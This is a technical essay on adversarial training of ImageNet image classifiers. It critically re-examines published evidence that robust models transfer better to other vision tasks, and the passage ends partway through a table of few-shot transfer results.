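# What the transfer performance of adversarially trained models shows about robust features

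## The claim, its terms and the argument behind it

Adversarial training makes an image classifier resistant to small changes in its input that are designed to cause errors. Before the network learns from a training image, an algorithm alters the image, within a set limit, in whatever way most raises the network's error. Researchers developed the method for security. Networks trained this way on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, label new ImageNet photographs less accurately than ordinary networks do. But when Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) reused both kinds of network for other image tasks in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, the adversarially trained ones were often more accurate.

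A popular explanation is that adversarial training removes brittle statistical cues and leaves features that are more general and closer to the ones people use. Utrera, Kravitz and colleagues (2020) make a strong version of this claim in *Adversarially-Trained Deep Nets Transfer Better*, writing that the features that survive are "independent of the idiosyncrasies present in the source training data". Salman and colleagues more cautiously called their results consistent with the idea that robustness improves features, and left that idea for future work to confirm or refute.

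### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, in the most damaging direction available, so that a model misclassifies it. In the best-known case, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy shifted a photograph's pixel values by 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record (*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, 2014). People cannot see the difference, but the label from GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, changed from "panda" to "gibbon" (reprinted in the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, 2019).

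Goodfellow and colleagues explained the effect with a linear model. If the model has n inputs and weights of average size m, then moving every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes the output by εmn. The output change grows with n, even though each input still moves by only ε. An image has many inputs, so small changes to each can add up to a large change in the output.

Standard training looks for network weights θ that make the average loss L (a measure of error) small over images x and labels y. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, replaced that average with an average of worst cases:

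$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

Here δ is the perturbation added to the image, and ε, the perturbation size, is the largest size allowed for δ. With ε = 0 the formula reduces to standard training. A network trained with ε above zero is a robust model, and the same network trained on unperturbed images is a standard model. Clean accuracy is accuracy on unperturbed test images. Robust accuracy is accuracy on test images that an attacker has perturbed within ε.

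Nobody can solve the inner maximisation exactly for a deep network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD). The algorithm starts at or near the original image and computes how the loss changes with each pixel value. It takes a small step in the direction that raises the loss. If the step has carried the image further than ε from the original, the algorithm moves it back to the nearest allowed point, and then it repeats the procedure. When the limit is on the largest single change, one step is

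$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y))\right)$$

where α is the step size and Π is the move back into the allowed region. The network then takes an ordinary training step on the perturbed image. Salman and colleagues used three PGD steps for each training image, and the robust models of Utrera and colleagues come from twenty.

The evidence that a few steps of PGD come close to the true maximum loss is empirical. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of five test images from small datasets of handwritten digits and photographs. The runs ended at many different perturbations but nearly the same loss. The researchers acknowledged that a much worse perturbation could still exist, so "robust" in practice means robust against the attacks that someone has tried.

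The meaning of ε depends on the norm used to measure δ, so values of ε under different norms can't be compared directly. Under the ℓ∞ norm, ε caps the change to each pixel value. Under the ℓ2 norm, it caps the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours has 150,528 values, each between 0 and 1. An ℓ2 limit of 3 lets an attacker change all of them by about 0.008, or two of the 255 brightness steps. It also lets the attacker change nine values from 0 to 1 and leave the rest alone. An ℓ∞ limit of 4/255 rules out the second attack but allows a change of four steps to every value, which has an ℓ2 length of about 6.

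Clean accuracy falls as ε rises. For ResNet-50, a common 50-layer network, Salman and colleagues report clean ImageNet accuracy of 75.80% at ε = 0, 73.16% at an ℓ2 limit of 0.5, 62.83% at 3 and 56.13% at 5.

### Robust and non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, explained this loss by dividing what a classifier learns into two kinds of feature. A feature, in their account, is any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one over the data. They worked with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ above zero, if it correlates with the label:

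$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[y\cdot f(x)\right]\ge\rho$$

It is γ-robustly useful, or simply robust, if it still correlates with the label by at least γ > 0 after an attacker has done the worst that the limit allows:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\inf_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} y\cdot f(x+\delta)\right]\ge\gamma$$

A useful non-robust feature satisfies the first condition and fails the second for every γ ≥ 0. A classifier computes a weighted sum of features and outputs the sign of that sum. In a deep network, the features are the activations of the last layer before the output.

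Putting numbers into a model from *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) shows how adversarial training can discard a predictive feature. Feature A is a single input that equals the label 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. Feature B is the average of 10,000 other inputs, each almost pure noise, with a variance of 1 and a mean of 0.04 in the direction of the label. Averaging cancels most of the noise, so B nearly always has the right sign. An attacker who can move every input by up to 0.08 can only shrink A from 1 to 0.92, which doesn't change its sign. But the same attacker can push all 10,000 inputs in B the same way, which moves their mean from 0.04 in the direction of the label to 0.04 in the opposite direction.

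| | Usefulness, clean | Usefulness, attacked | Right, clean | Right, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature A | 0.90 | 0.82 | 95% | 95% |
| Feature B | 0.97 | −0.97 | 99.997% | 0.003% |

Standard training favours B, since B predicts the label better. Tsipras and colleagues proved that in this setting a standard linear classifier (a support vector machine) has clean accuracy above 99% and robust accuracy below 1%, while its adversarially trained counterpart scores 95% on both. Dropping B lowers the robust classifier's clean accuracy by almost five points. More data would not recover them, because any classifier with 99% clean accuracy on this distribution has at most 19% robust accuracy. Other distributions don't have this conflict, and Ilyas and colleagues describe one on which adversarial training finds a classifier that is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust.

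Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real photographs contain anything like feature B, using CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. For each training image, they picked a class at random, perturbed the image slightly until a standard model assigned it to that class, and relabelled it with that class. To a person, the new dataset looks mislabelled, because the original objects are still plainly visible. They then trained a new network on this dataset and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled images. It got 63.3% right, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for normal training. The visible content of the training images had almost no relation to their labels, so the network must have learned mostly from the perturbations. The perturbations do contain a little robust information, but according to a follow-up analysis that Ilyas and colleagues cite, it accounts for only a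 small part of the accuracy.

The experiment is good evidence that useful non-robust features exist. It doesn't show that they explain every adversarial example, and Ilyas and colleagues said so. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) uses the term "adversarial bugs" for examples that exploit blind spots in one set of weights without using any feature of the data. Adversarial training also penalises these bugs, so a rise in robust accuracy doesn't by itself measure how much a network's features have changed.

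Whether a feature is useful or robust depends on the data, because both conditions are averages over a particular distribution D. The robust condition also depends on ε. A feature that is useful and robust on ImageNet may therefore not help to tell one aircraft model from another, and a new task may need a feature that ImageNet training discarded as non-robust.

### Reusing a trained network

Transfer learning takes a network trained on a source task, here usually ImageNet, and adapts it to a target task, which often has far fewer labelled images. The experiments use three methods of adaptation.

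In fixed-feature transfer the experimenter freezes the pretrained weights, removes the output layer and trains a new linear classifier on the last-layer features. The resulting accuracy shows how well a linear rule can separate the target classes with the features as they stand. (Salman and colleagues froze the weights but let the statistics that the normalisation layers use to rescale activations go on adapting, so their features are not quite fixed.)

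Full-network transfer starts from the pretrained weights and updates all of them on the target task. It usually gives higher accuracy, but the updates may change the pretrained features.

Partial transfer lies in between. Utrera and colleagues retrained the output layer and the last 0, 1, 3 or 9 blocks of a ResNet-50, where each block has three convolutional layers, and froze everything earlier. Retraining 0 blocks is fixed-feature transfer, while retraining 9 changes more than half of the network. These experiments use unperturbed target images to adapt both the robust and the standard model, which differ only in their source training. The transfer gap is the robust model's accuracy on the target task minus the standard model's, in percentage points.

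### Why robust models should have transferred worse

Before 2020, the best evidence suggested that robust models would transfer worse than standard ones. Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018), in *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, compared 16 networks on 12 target datasets, with between 2,040 and 75,750 training images each. A network's ImageNet accuracy correlated strongly with its average accuracy on the targets (0.99 with fixed features, 0.96 when they updated the whole network). Their networks ranged from 71.6% to 80.8% on ImageNet, so a robust ResNet-50 at 62.83% falls well below the weakest of them. Ilyas and colleagues' account suggests the same outcome, since a network that has discarded useful features leaves fewer for a new classifier to use.

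But the correlation held across architectures that Kornblith and colleagues had trained with one shared recipe. When they used publicly available networks trained with different recipes, the fixed-feature correlation was low and no longer statistically significant. They traced this to four training settings, including two common regularisers, dropout and label smoothing. These settings changed ImageNet accuracy by less than one point, but they affected fixed-feature transfer by about as much as the difference between the worst and best ImageNet models. Adversarial training also changes the recipe while keeping the architecture constant, and ImageNet accuracy had already proved a poor predictor of transfer for changes of that kind. The prediction that robust models would transfer worse was reasonable, but the evidence for it was weaker than a correlation of 0.99 suggests.

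There was also reason to expect the opposite. *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues, 2019) had proposed treating robustness as a prior, a built-in preference for some features over others. The benefit of a good prior might outweigh the loss of accuracy.

### The argument in five premises

The inference from transfer results to general, human-like features is still in use. *Ignition Phase* (2025), a paper on faster adversarial training, describes a line of research that aims at "more human-aligned, genuinely robust features". Written out in full, the inference has five premises:

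1. Robust models transfer better than standard models.
2. They do so across target tasks and conditions.
3. The gain comes from the features they learned in adversarial training.
4. The adapted model still relies on robust features.
5. Those features are closer to human ones.

To show that robust models transfer better at all, an experimenter has to compare networks that differ only in ε, with the same architecture, source data and tuning effort. Kornblith and colleagues found that architecture predicts target accuracy to some degree even without pretraining, so comparing a robust model of one architecture with a standard model of another can't separate the effect of robustness from that of architecture. Showing that the advantage is general requires comparisons across targets close to ImageNet and far from it, plentiful and scarce target data, shallow and deep fine-tuning, and several architectures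 and pretraining methods. Cases where the robust model transfers worse count as much toward this question as cases where it transfers better.

Attributing the gain to robust features is harder, because adversarial training has other effects too. It is a strong regulariser and a form of data augmentation, and Kornblith and colleagues show that regularisation settings can change transfer accuracy substantially without adversarial training. Control models could help separate these effects if they had one of the side effects without the robustness, or the robustness without the side effect. Scores from fine-tuning the whole network can be especially uninformative, because pretraining may barely affect them. On Stanford Cars, a dataset of car models, Kornblith and colleagues got 92.7% from a network trained from scratch and 93.3% from the same architecture pretrained on ImageNet, a difference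 of only 0.6 percentage points.

Fine-tuning on unperturbed images minimises the standard loss, which any predictive feature can help reduce, robust or not. A network that starts with robust features could therefore learn non-robust ones from the target data and rely on those for its accuracy. Checking for this requires examining the network after fine-tuning, for instance by attacking it on the target task.

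Tsipras and colleagues reasoned that humans ignore small pixel changes, so a network trained to ignore them should be better aligned with human vision. Such a network shares this insensitivity with people, but the two may still respond to different things in an image. Testing whether they do requires comparing the network directly with human judgements or errors.

A high transfer score alone is directly relevant only to the first premise. It measures how often a model's labels are correct, and a model can label images correctly using features that no person would recognise. One CIFAR-10 network did so, reaching 63.3% accuracy after training on images whose labels looked wrong to people.

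## Do robust ImageNet models transfer better?

Whether robust ImageNet models transfer better depends on the target task. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, Salman and colleagues found that robust models beat standard ones in almost every comparison, across ten architectures and two norms. On their other ten target datasets, the advantage is usually small, and much of it comes from one unusually weak standard network. The study's largest gaps, 14 and 21 points on the two CIFAR datasets, shrink to about three points or disappear when the robust models are compared with standard models from other research groups.

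### Twelve classification tasks

Salman and colleagues trained four architectures on ImageNet: ResNet-18, ResNet-50, and two wider versions of ResNet-50, WRN-50-2 (twice as wide) and WRN-50-4 (four times as wide). For each architecture, they made one standard version and nine robust ones, with ℓ2 perturbation limits (ε) of 0.01, 0.03, 0.05, 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 1, 3 and 5. They trained every network from scratch for 90 epochs (passes through the training data) with the same optimiser settings, so networks of one architecture should differ only in ε.

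They then reused the networks on 12 datasets. Eleven come from the study by Kornblith and colleagues, and the twelfth is Caltech-256, a collection of object photographs. For fixed-feature transfer, they trained the new linear classifier for 150 epochs with stochastic gradient descent on randomly cropped and mirrored images, trying initial learning rates of 0.01 and 0.001. They used the same settings for full-network transfer.

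For each dataset and method, they searched for the best learning rate and architecture, and for robust models also the best ε. They then reran the best combination with ten new random seeds and averaged the results, so that a lucky run in the search would not count. They compared the two averages using Welch's t-test, which estimates whether a difference is larger than run-to-run variation would explain, without assuming that both models vary by the same amount.

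| Target dataset | Fixed-feature: standard | Fixed-feature: robust | Gap | Full-network: standard | Full-network: robust | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft (aircraft models) | 38.52 | 44.24 | +5.72 | 86.19 | 86.26 | +0.07 |
| Birdsnap (bird species) | 48.40 | 50.75 | +2.35 | 75.90 | 76.41 | +0.51 |
| Caltech-101 (objects) | 90.01 | 92.54 | +2.53 | 94.85 | 95.67 | +0.82 |
| Caltech-256 (objects) | 82.87 | 85.16 | +2.29 | 86.54 | 87.92 | +1.38 |
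| Cars (car models) | 44.54 | 51.35 | +6.81 | 91.37 | 91.37 | 0.00 |
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 81.29 | 95.50 | +14.21 | 97.72 | 98.70 | +0.98 |
| CIFAR-100 (objects) | 60.08 | 81.16 | +21.08 | 86.20 | 89.22 | +3.02 |
| DTD (textures) | 70.32 | 70.38 | +0.06 | 76.11 | 77.05 | +0.94 |
| Flowers (flower species) | 91.83 | 92.05 | +0.22 | 97.13 | 96.94 | −0.19 |
| Food (dishes) | 65.73 | 69.32 | +3.59 | 88.61 | 89.10 | +0.49 |
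| Pets (cat and dog breeds) | 91.92 | 92.08 | +0.16 | 94.43 | 94.36 | −0.07 |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 56.02 | 58.80 | +2.78 | 63.90 | 64.97 | +1.07 |

With fixed features, the robust model has the higher average on all twelve datasets, though by less than a quarter of a point on textures, Flowers and Pets. The mean gap is 5.2 points, or 2.7 without the two CIFAR datasets. With full-network transfer, the mean gap is 0.75 points, or 0.5 without CIFAR. In that setting, the robust model was significantly better on eight datasets, and the test was inconclusive on Aircraft, Cars, Flowers and Pets.

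Some of the small full-network gaps matter more than their size suggests, because accuracy was already close to 100%. On CIFAR-10, the robust model cuts the error rate from 2.28% to 1.30%, a reduction of more than two-fifths. On CIFAR-100, the reduction is about a fifth.

### Detecting and outlining objects

Salman and colleagues also tried tasks other than classification. Object detection requires finding each object in an image and drawing a box around it, and instance segmentation requires marking the exact pixels that belong to each object. Systems for these tasks usually start from a network pretrained on ImageNet. The researchers started from robust and standard versions of ResNet-50 and left everything else at the default settings of Detectron2, a software library for detection and segmentation. They scored the results by average precision (AP), which rewards both finding objects and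 avoiding false detections.

On PASCAL VOC, a detection dataset, they compared one standard network with twelve robust ones. They lacked the resources for a full comparison on COCO, a larger dataset used for both detection and segmentation. They first ran a shortened training schedule starting from the network at each available ε and selected the three robust networks with the highest box AP. They then ran the full schedule from those three and the standard network. The best robust network beat the standard one on all three tasks.

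This comparison again uses the best of several robust networks but only one standard network, and on COCO the shortlist was itself based on detection scores. The standard network was also a weak baseline, because Detectron2's defaults suit a slightly different, older release of ResNet-50. Other users had already noticed that the version in this study performs worse with those defaults. Salman and colleagues also compared their results with the published scores for the older release. Their best robust networks still scored higher, except in COCO detection, where the older standard network led by 0.07 AP. Since that is practically a tie, the detection results support a modest advantage for robust networks at best.

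### More chances for the robust side

In the classification experiments, each standard score is the best of four networks and each robust score is the best of thirty-six. The ten runs appear to repeat only the adaptation step, with fresh seeds but the same source network. If so, they protect against luck in the adaptation but not against luck in the source network's ImageNet training. The t-test would then ignore variation between source networks, and a "significant" difference would be significant only for these particular networks.

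The two sides of the table also differ in architecture. Salman and colleagues list fixed-feature scores for every network in an appendix, where WRN-50-4, the widest network, has the highest robust score on all twelve datasets. It has the highest standard score on only two, Pets and SUN397. ResNet-18, the smallest network, has the highest standard score on Aircraft. The fixed-feature gaps therefore compare a very wide robust network mostly with narrower standard ones.

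The standard WRN-50-4 rarely beats its robust versions because it transfers unusually badly. With fixed features it gets 57.68% on CIFAR-100, while the version trained with ε = 0.01 gets 72.88%. An ℓ2 limit of 0.01, spread evenly over an image, changes each pixel value by less than a hundredth of one brightness step. Training with such a limit is almost standard training, and the two networks have nearly the same ImageNet accuracy (77.91% and 78.02%). In the other three architectures, going from ε = 0 to 0.01 changes the CIFAR-100 score by about two points at most. In WRN-50-4 it raises the score on eleven of the twelve datasets, including by 8.0 points on Aircraft and 4.2 on Food. Robustness is unlikely to have caused a jump that appears in only one architecture and at such a small ε. The standard WRN-50-4 probably differed in some other way, or something went wrong with it.

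Comparing networks of the same architecture avoids most of this problem. The next table makes this comparison for ResNet-50, using the appendix scores. The first column of gaps still uses the best of nine values of ε for the robust networks. The other two columns fix ε at 0.5, an intermediate value that lowers ImageNet accuracy by only 2.6 points.

| Target dataset | Fixed-feature gap, best ε | Fixed-feature gap, ε = 0.5 | Full-network gap, ε = 0.5 |
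|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | +4.56 | +4.37 | −0.85 |
| Birdsnap | +0.84 | −0.87 | −0.17 |
| Caltech-101 | +2.12 | +2.09 | +0.37 |
| Caltech-256 | +0.30 | −1.00 | −0.17 |
| Cars | +2.76 | +2.76 | −0.38 |
| CIFAR-10 | +15.16 | +11.49 | +0.66 |
| CIFAR-100 | +21.49 | +16.24 | +1.62 |
| DTD (textures) | +2.07 | −2.93 | −1.90 |
| Flowers | −0.02 | −0.76 | −0.66 |
| Food | +0.46 | −1.26 | −0.13 |
| Pets | +0.35 | −1.35 | −0.99 |
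| SUN397 | +0.13 | −1.26 | −0.96 |

The CIFAR gaps are as large as before, so the weak WRN-50-4 did not cause them. The gaps on Aircraft, Cars and Caltech-101 also remain, though they are smaller. On six of the other seven datasets, the best of nine robust networks is level with the standard network or less than one point ahead. The two-point gap on the seventh, textures, looks like noise, because it comes from the network with ε = 0.01, and the networks at ε = 0 and 0.03 both score about two points lower. The results for WRN-50-2 are similar, and its standard version beats all nine robust versions on textures, Flowers, Food and SUN397.

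At ε = 0.5, the robust ResNet-50 does better than the standard one on five of twelve datasets with fixed features and on three of twelve with full-network transfer. It does worse on the rest. At ε = 0.05, it does better on nine datasets with fixed features and six with full-network transfer, but few of those gains exceed one point outside CIFAR, Aircraft and Cars. The best ε varies widely between datasets, so anyone who wants to benefit from a robust model has to search for it.

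Salman and colleagues also trained standard and robust versions of six more architectures (DenseNet-161, ResNeXt-50, VGG16, MobileNet-v2, ShuffleNet and MNASNet), using a single, larger ε of 3 for the robust versions. They then updated all the weights of each model on seven of the target datasets. The robust version was more accurate in all twelve comparisons on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On the other five datasets, it was more accurate in only one of thirty comparisons, by 0.11 points (MobileNet-v2 on Caltech-101).

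The researchers had run these six architectures to test an explanation for why ImageNet accuracy failed to predict transfer. They proposed that accuracy and robustness each help transfer when the other stays constant, but that raising ε increases robustness and lowers accuracy. The results support the claim that accuracy helps when robustness is constant. Among the six robust networks, those with higher ImageNet accuracy did better on CIFAR-10, and ImageNet accuracy accounted for 97% of the variation in their scores, compared with 79% for the standard versions. The CIFAR results also fit well with the claim that more robustness helps at equal accuracy. DenseNet-161 with ε = 3 has an ImageNet accuracy of 66.12%, close to the standard MobileNet-v2's 65.26%, and it scores 98.67% on CIFAR-10 against 95.86%. But the two networks also differ in architecture, so robustness alone may not explain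 the difference.

### How strong were the standard baselines?

A large transfer gap can come from a high robust score or a low standard one. Two other groups, Kornblith and colleagues and Chen and colleagues (2020), have published fixed-feature scores for standard ResNet-50s on most of the same datasets. Chen and colleagues' paper, *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, introduced SimCLR, a method for training image networks without labels, but the relevant scores here are from the ordinary networks they trained with labels for comparison. The table omits Caltech-256, which neither group used, and Birdsnap, which the studies divided differently into training and test images.

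| Target dataset | Salman and colleagues: standard | Salman and colleagues: best robust ResNet-50 | Kornblith and colleagues: standard | Chen and colleagues: standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 37.27 | 41.83 | 58.5 | 61.0 |
| Caltech-101 | 88.95 | 91.07 | 92.7 | 94.5 |
| Cars | 44.52 | 47.28 | 59.5 | 66.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 79.61 | 94.77 | 91.8 | 93.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 57.94 | 79.43 | 76.0 | 78.3 |
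| DTD (textures) | 68.14 | 70.21 | 74.9 | 74.9 |
| Flowers | 91.28 | 91.26 | 93.2 | 94.7 |
| Food | 65.49 | 65.95 | 74.1 | 72.3 |
| Pets | 90.92 | 91.27 | 91.5 | 91.5 |
| SUN397 | 54.69 | 54.82 | 62.5 | 61.9 |

Salman and colleagues' scores for standard models are the lowest in every row, by more than 20 points on Aircraft and at least 12 on CIFAR-10. Their standard ResNet-50 even scores lower on CIFAR-10 than the weakest of the sixteen networks that Kornblith and colleagues tested, a small MobileNet with 88.2%.

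The procedures differ in several ways. Kornblith and colleagues computed each image's features once with the frozen network and fitted a logistic regression to them. This problem has a single optimum, which their algorithm can approach closely. They chose the regularisation strength for each dataset from 45 values. Chen and colleagues did almost the same. Salman and colleagues used stochastic gradient descent with one fixed regularisation strength and two learning rates. Their normalisation statistics also kept adapting, so the features changed while the classifier trained. The procedures also differ in random cropping, but Kornblith and colleagues got nearly the same average results from logistic regression with and without such augmentation.

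Pretraining also differs. Chen and colleagues trained their standard networks for 1,000 epochs with strong cropping, colour distortion and blur, and acknowledged that this gave significantly better fixed-feature scores on some datasets than ordinary 90-epoch training. Their column is therefore a hard baseline to beat, while the column from Kornblith and colleagues is closer to ordinary training.

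Most of the shortfall probably arose when Salman and colleagues trained a classifier on top of frozen ImageNet weights, because the weights themselves seem to have been as good a starting point as those of Kornblith and colleagues. When Salman and colleagues updated all the weights of their standard ResNet-50, it scored 97.20% on CIFAR-10, 85.62% on Aircraft and 75.09% on textures. Kornblith and colleagues report 96.77%, 86.6% and 75.2% for theirs. Among the ten datasets in the table, the largest difference is 2.5 points, on SUN397.

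The table weakens the evidence that robust features transfer better to Aircraft or Food. On Aircraft, the robust ResNet-50 scores 4.6 points higher than the standard one, but both score at least 16 points below what a linear classifier can get from a standard ResNet-50. The 4.6-point gap may only reflect which network loses less accuracy when the classifier is poorly fitted. The table doesn't show that robust features transfer worse to these datasets, because a better procedure might raise the robust scores as well.

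On CIFAR-10 the size of the gap can't survive, whatever happens to the robust score. A lead of 15 points over a baseline of 91.8% would require an accuracy of 107%. If the robust ResNet-50 keeps its score of 94.77%, its lead is 3.0 points over the network of Kornblith and colleagues and 1.2 over that of Chen and colleagues. On CIFAR-100 the corresponding leads are 3.4 and 1.1 points. For very wide networks they vanish: Chen and colleagues got 95.7% and 81.2% from a standard ResNet-50 with four times the usual width, and the robust WRN-50-4 got 95.50% and 81.16%. (The two networks may not widen the same layers, so this is a rough match.)

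The full-network gaps on CIFAR are much smaller, but they hold up better against other groups' results. The robust ResNet-50 with ε = 3 reaches 98.15% on CIFAR-10 and 87.26% on CIFAR-100. Standard ResNet-50s from two outside groups got 96.77% and 97.5% on CIFAR-10, and 84.5% and 86.4% on CIFAR-100. The widest robust network also beats the widest standard one from Chen and colleagues, by 0.4 and 0.5 points. The robust models scored higher even though the outside groups tuned theirs far more thoroughly, trying seven learning rates and eight weight decay settings for each dataset.

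The studies share eight other datasets. The best robust full-network score is higher than that of the wide standard network from Chen and colleagues on three of them (Caltech-101, Food and Pets) and lower on five. On Pets, the standard model from Salman and colleagues also beats Chen and colleagues' network, so robustness does not explain the higher score there. These comparisons give no sign of a general advantage for robust models outside CIFAR.

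The outside baselines also cast doubt on a second finding. Salman and colleagues reported that robust models transfer better as they get wider, while standard models level off or get worse, and suggested that still wider networks might increase the advantage of robustness. But their widest standard network is the strange WRN-50-4, whose fixed-feature score on CIFAR-100 is 57.68%, lower than the 60.14% of the network half as wide. Networks trained with ε = 0.01, which is almost the same as standard training, improve with width from 59.52% to 72.88%. Among the standard networks of Chen and colleagues, quadrupling the width of ResNet-50 raised the fixed-feature score on ten of twelve datasets, including from 78.3% to 81.2% on CIFAR-100. Standard models therefore seem to benefit from width as well, at least in this range.

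### Agreement and disagreement from other groups

Utrera and colleagues, who studied the question at the same time, also concluded that robust models transfer better. Their comparison is the closest to an independent replication from that period. It covers one architecture, ResNet-50, and six target datasets, mostly with small training sets. The targets again include CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. For the main comparison, they used a single robust model, trained with an ℓ2 limit of ε = 3, so their result depends less on a search over ε. However, they chose that model from three because it transferred best.

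In an earlier study, *Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning*, Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues (2019) found the reverse on the same datasets. They wanted to transfer robustness from one task to another without repeating adversarial training on the target task. They adversarially trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with perturbations limited to an ℓ∞ norm of 5/255. To save computation, they used "free" adversarial training, which goes over each batch of images several times (four here) and updates the perturbation and the network weights together. The network was 59.05% accurate on ImageNet.

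They enlarged the CIFAR images to ImageNet size and retrained only the last layer of the robust model and of a standard ResNet-50 on unperturbed images. The standard model had higher clean accuracy than the robust one on both CIFAR-10 (90.49% against 88.33%) and CIFAR-100 (72.84% against 68.88%). The transfer gaps are therefore −2.2 and −4.0 points, whereas Salman and colleagues found gaps of about +15 and +21 points for the same architecture and kind of transfer.

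Utrera and colleagues addressed this conflict in their discussion of earlier work, noting that the robust model of Shafahi and colleagues had an ℓ∞ limit, whereas their own ℓ2 model transferred better than a standard one. The implied explanation, that the choice of norm decides the outcome, is somewhat plausible because the ℓ2 model also did better than two ℓ∞ models in their own experiments.

Salman and colleagues have results that test this explanation. They trained ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 with five ℓ∞ limits and reused them for both CIFAR datasets. The fixed-feature scores for ResNet-50 were:

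| ℓ∞ limit | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard) | 78.16 | 55.57 |
| 0.5/255 | 90.55 | 72.89 |
| 1/255 | 91.51 | 74.16 |
| 2/255 | 92.74 | 76.22 |
| 4/255 | 93.35 | 77.17 |
| 8/255 | 93.68 | 76.70 |

The standard scores are one to two points lower than in the paper's main set of results, so differences of a point or two between its tables mean little. Every ℓ∞ model beats the standard one by at least 12 points. Robust models also score higher with ResNet-18 and with full-network transfer, though by smaller margins. Across both architectures, both datasets and both transfer methods, the robust model scores higher in all forty comparisons. The limit of 5/255 that Shafahi and colleagues used lies between two values that worked well. The ℓ2 models are slightly better, with a best score of 94.77% on CIFAR-10, but a one-point difference between norms is too small to account for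 the difference between a gap of +15 and one of −2.

The difference in baselines explains much more of the disagreement. On CIFAR-10, the standard model of Shafahi and colleagues scores 12.3 points higher than the one in this table, while their robust model scores 5.0 points lower than the robust model at 4/255. These gaps add up to the 17-point disagreement, and about 70% of it comes from the standard models. The proportions are similar on CIFAR-100, where their standard model is 17.3 points higher and their robust one 8.3 points lower. Like Salman and colleagues, Shafahi and colleagues trained only a last layer, with gradient descent and a similar learning rate, but for a third as many epochs. They still got above 90% on CIFAR-10, which is further evidence that Salman and colleagues underestimated what standard features can do.

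It is less clear why the robust model of Shafahi and colleagues did worse than comparable ones. Its ImageNet accuracy is in line with those of the 4/255 and 8/255 models (63.86% and 54.53%), so poor classification doesn't explain the result. Free adversarial training may produce different features from the usual method, and the two groups also trained their last layers differently. Because the standard baseline is already 90% or more, such details can decide which model does better. The sign of the fixed-feature gap on CIFAR is therefore less certain than the table of Salman and colleagues suggests, and the full-network results are firmer evidence that robust models have an advantage on CIFAR.

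Shafahi and colleagues also tested transfer from source datasets other than ImageNet, and there the robust models did much worse than the standard ones. When a wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-100 was reused for CIFAR-10, the standard source reached 83.05% accuracy and the robust one 72.05%. From one half of the CIFAR-100 classes to the other half, the scores were 71.44% and 58.48%, and from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100 they were 49.66% and 41.59%. Adversarial training had greatly reduced the source networks' accuracy on their original tasks. On all of CIFAR-100, the robust network scored 59.87% and the standard one 78.84%, a larger drop than for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet at an ℓ2 limit of 3. The source and target images were also equally small, whereas an ImageNet network receives CIFAR images enlarged sevenfold in each direction, which makes a given perturbation less destructive to their content. The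 advantage of robust models on CIFAR thus holds for models pretrained on ImageNet and can reverse when the source dataset is smaller.

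## How target data and depth of fine-tuning change the gap

The robust model's lead is largest when the target task has few labelled images or when most of the network stays frozen. The lead usually falls below one point when labels are plentiful and enough layers are trainable. Utrera and colleagues varied the number of target images. In *Adversarial Training Reduces Information and Improves Transferability* (2021), Terzi, Achille and colleagues varied how much of the network they retrained.

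### From 100 images to the whole dataset

Utrera and colleagues started from four publicly available ResNet-50s. The standard model has 76.13% accuracy on ImageNet. The three robust models have accuracies of 57.90% (ℓ2 limit of 3), 62.42% (ℓ∞ limit of 4/255) and 47.91% (ℓ∞ limit of 8/255). The target datasets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN (photographs of house numbers), MNIST (handwritten digits), KMNIST (handwritten Japanese characters) and Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothes).

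From each dataset they drew random subsets of 100, 200, 400 and so on up to 25,600 images, and they also used the full training set. Fine-tuning each source model on each subset at all four depths (0, 1, 3 or 9 blocks), with an average of fifteen random seeds, gives their total of 14,400 fine-tuned models. (Their list of seeds has fewer repeats for the largest subsets and implies about 12,600.)

The main comparison is between the standard and ℓ2 models, with three blocks retrained. The table shows the results for two datasets. The "from scratch" column is for a ResNet-50 with random initial weights and all layers trained on SVHN alone.

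| Training images | SVHN: standard | SVHN: robust | Gap | SVHN: from scratch | CIFAR-10: standard | CIFAR-10: robust | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23.50 | 37.90 | +14.40 | 19.14 | 48.49 | 51.89 | +3.40 |
| 200 | 29.37 | 50.89 | +21.52 | 19.16 | 57.44 | 64.05 | +6.61 |
| 400 | 37.30 | 61.97 | +24.67 | 19.36 | 66.84 | 71.65 | +4.81 |
| 800 | 49.17 | 71.19 | +22.02 | 19.51 | 74.20 | 78.68 | +4.48 |
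| 1,600 | 62.14 | 77.84 | +15.70 | 19.60 | 79.74 | 83.76 | +4.02 |
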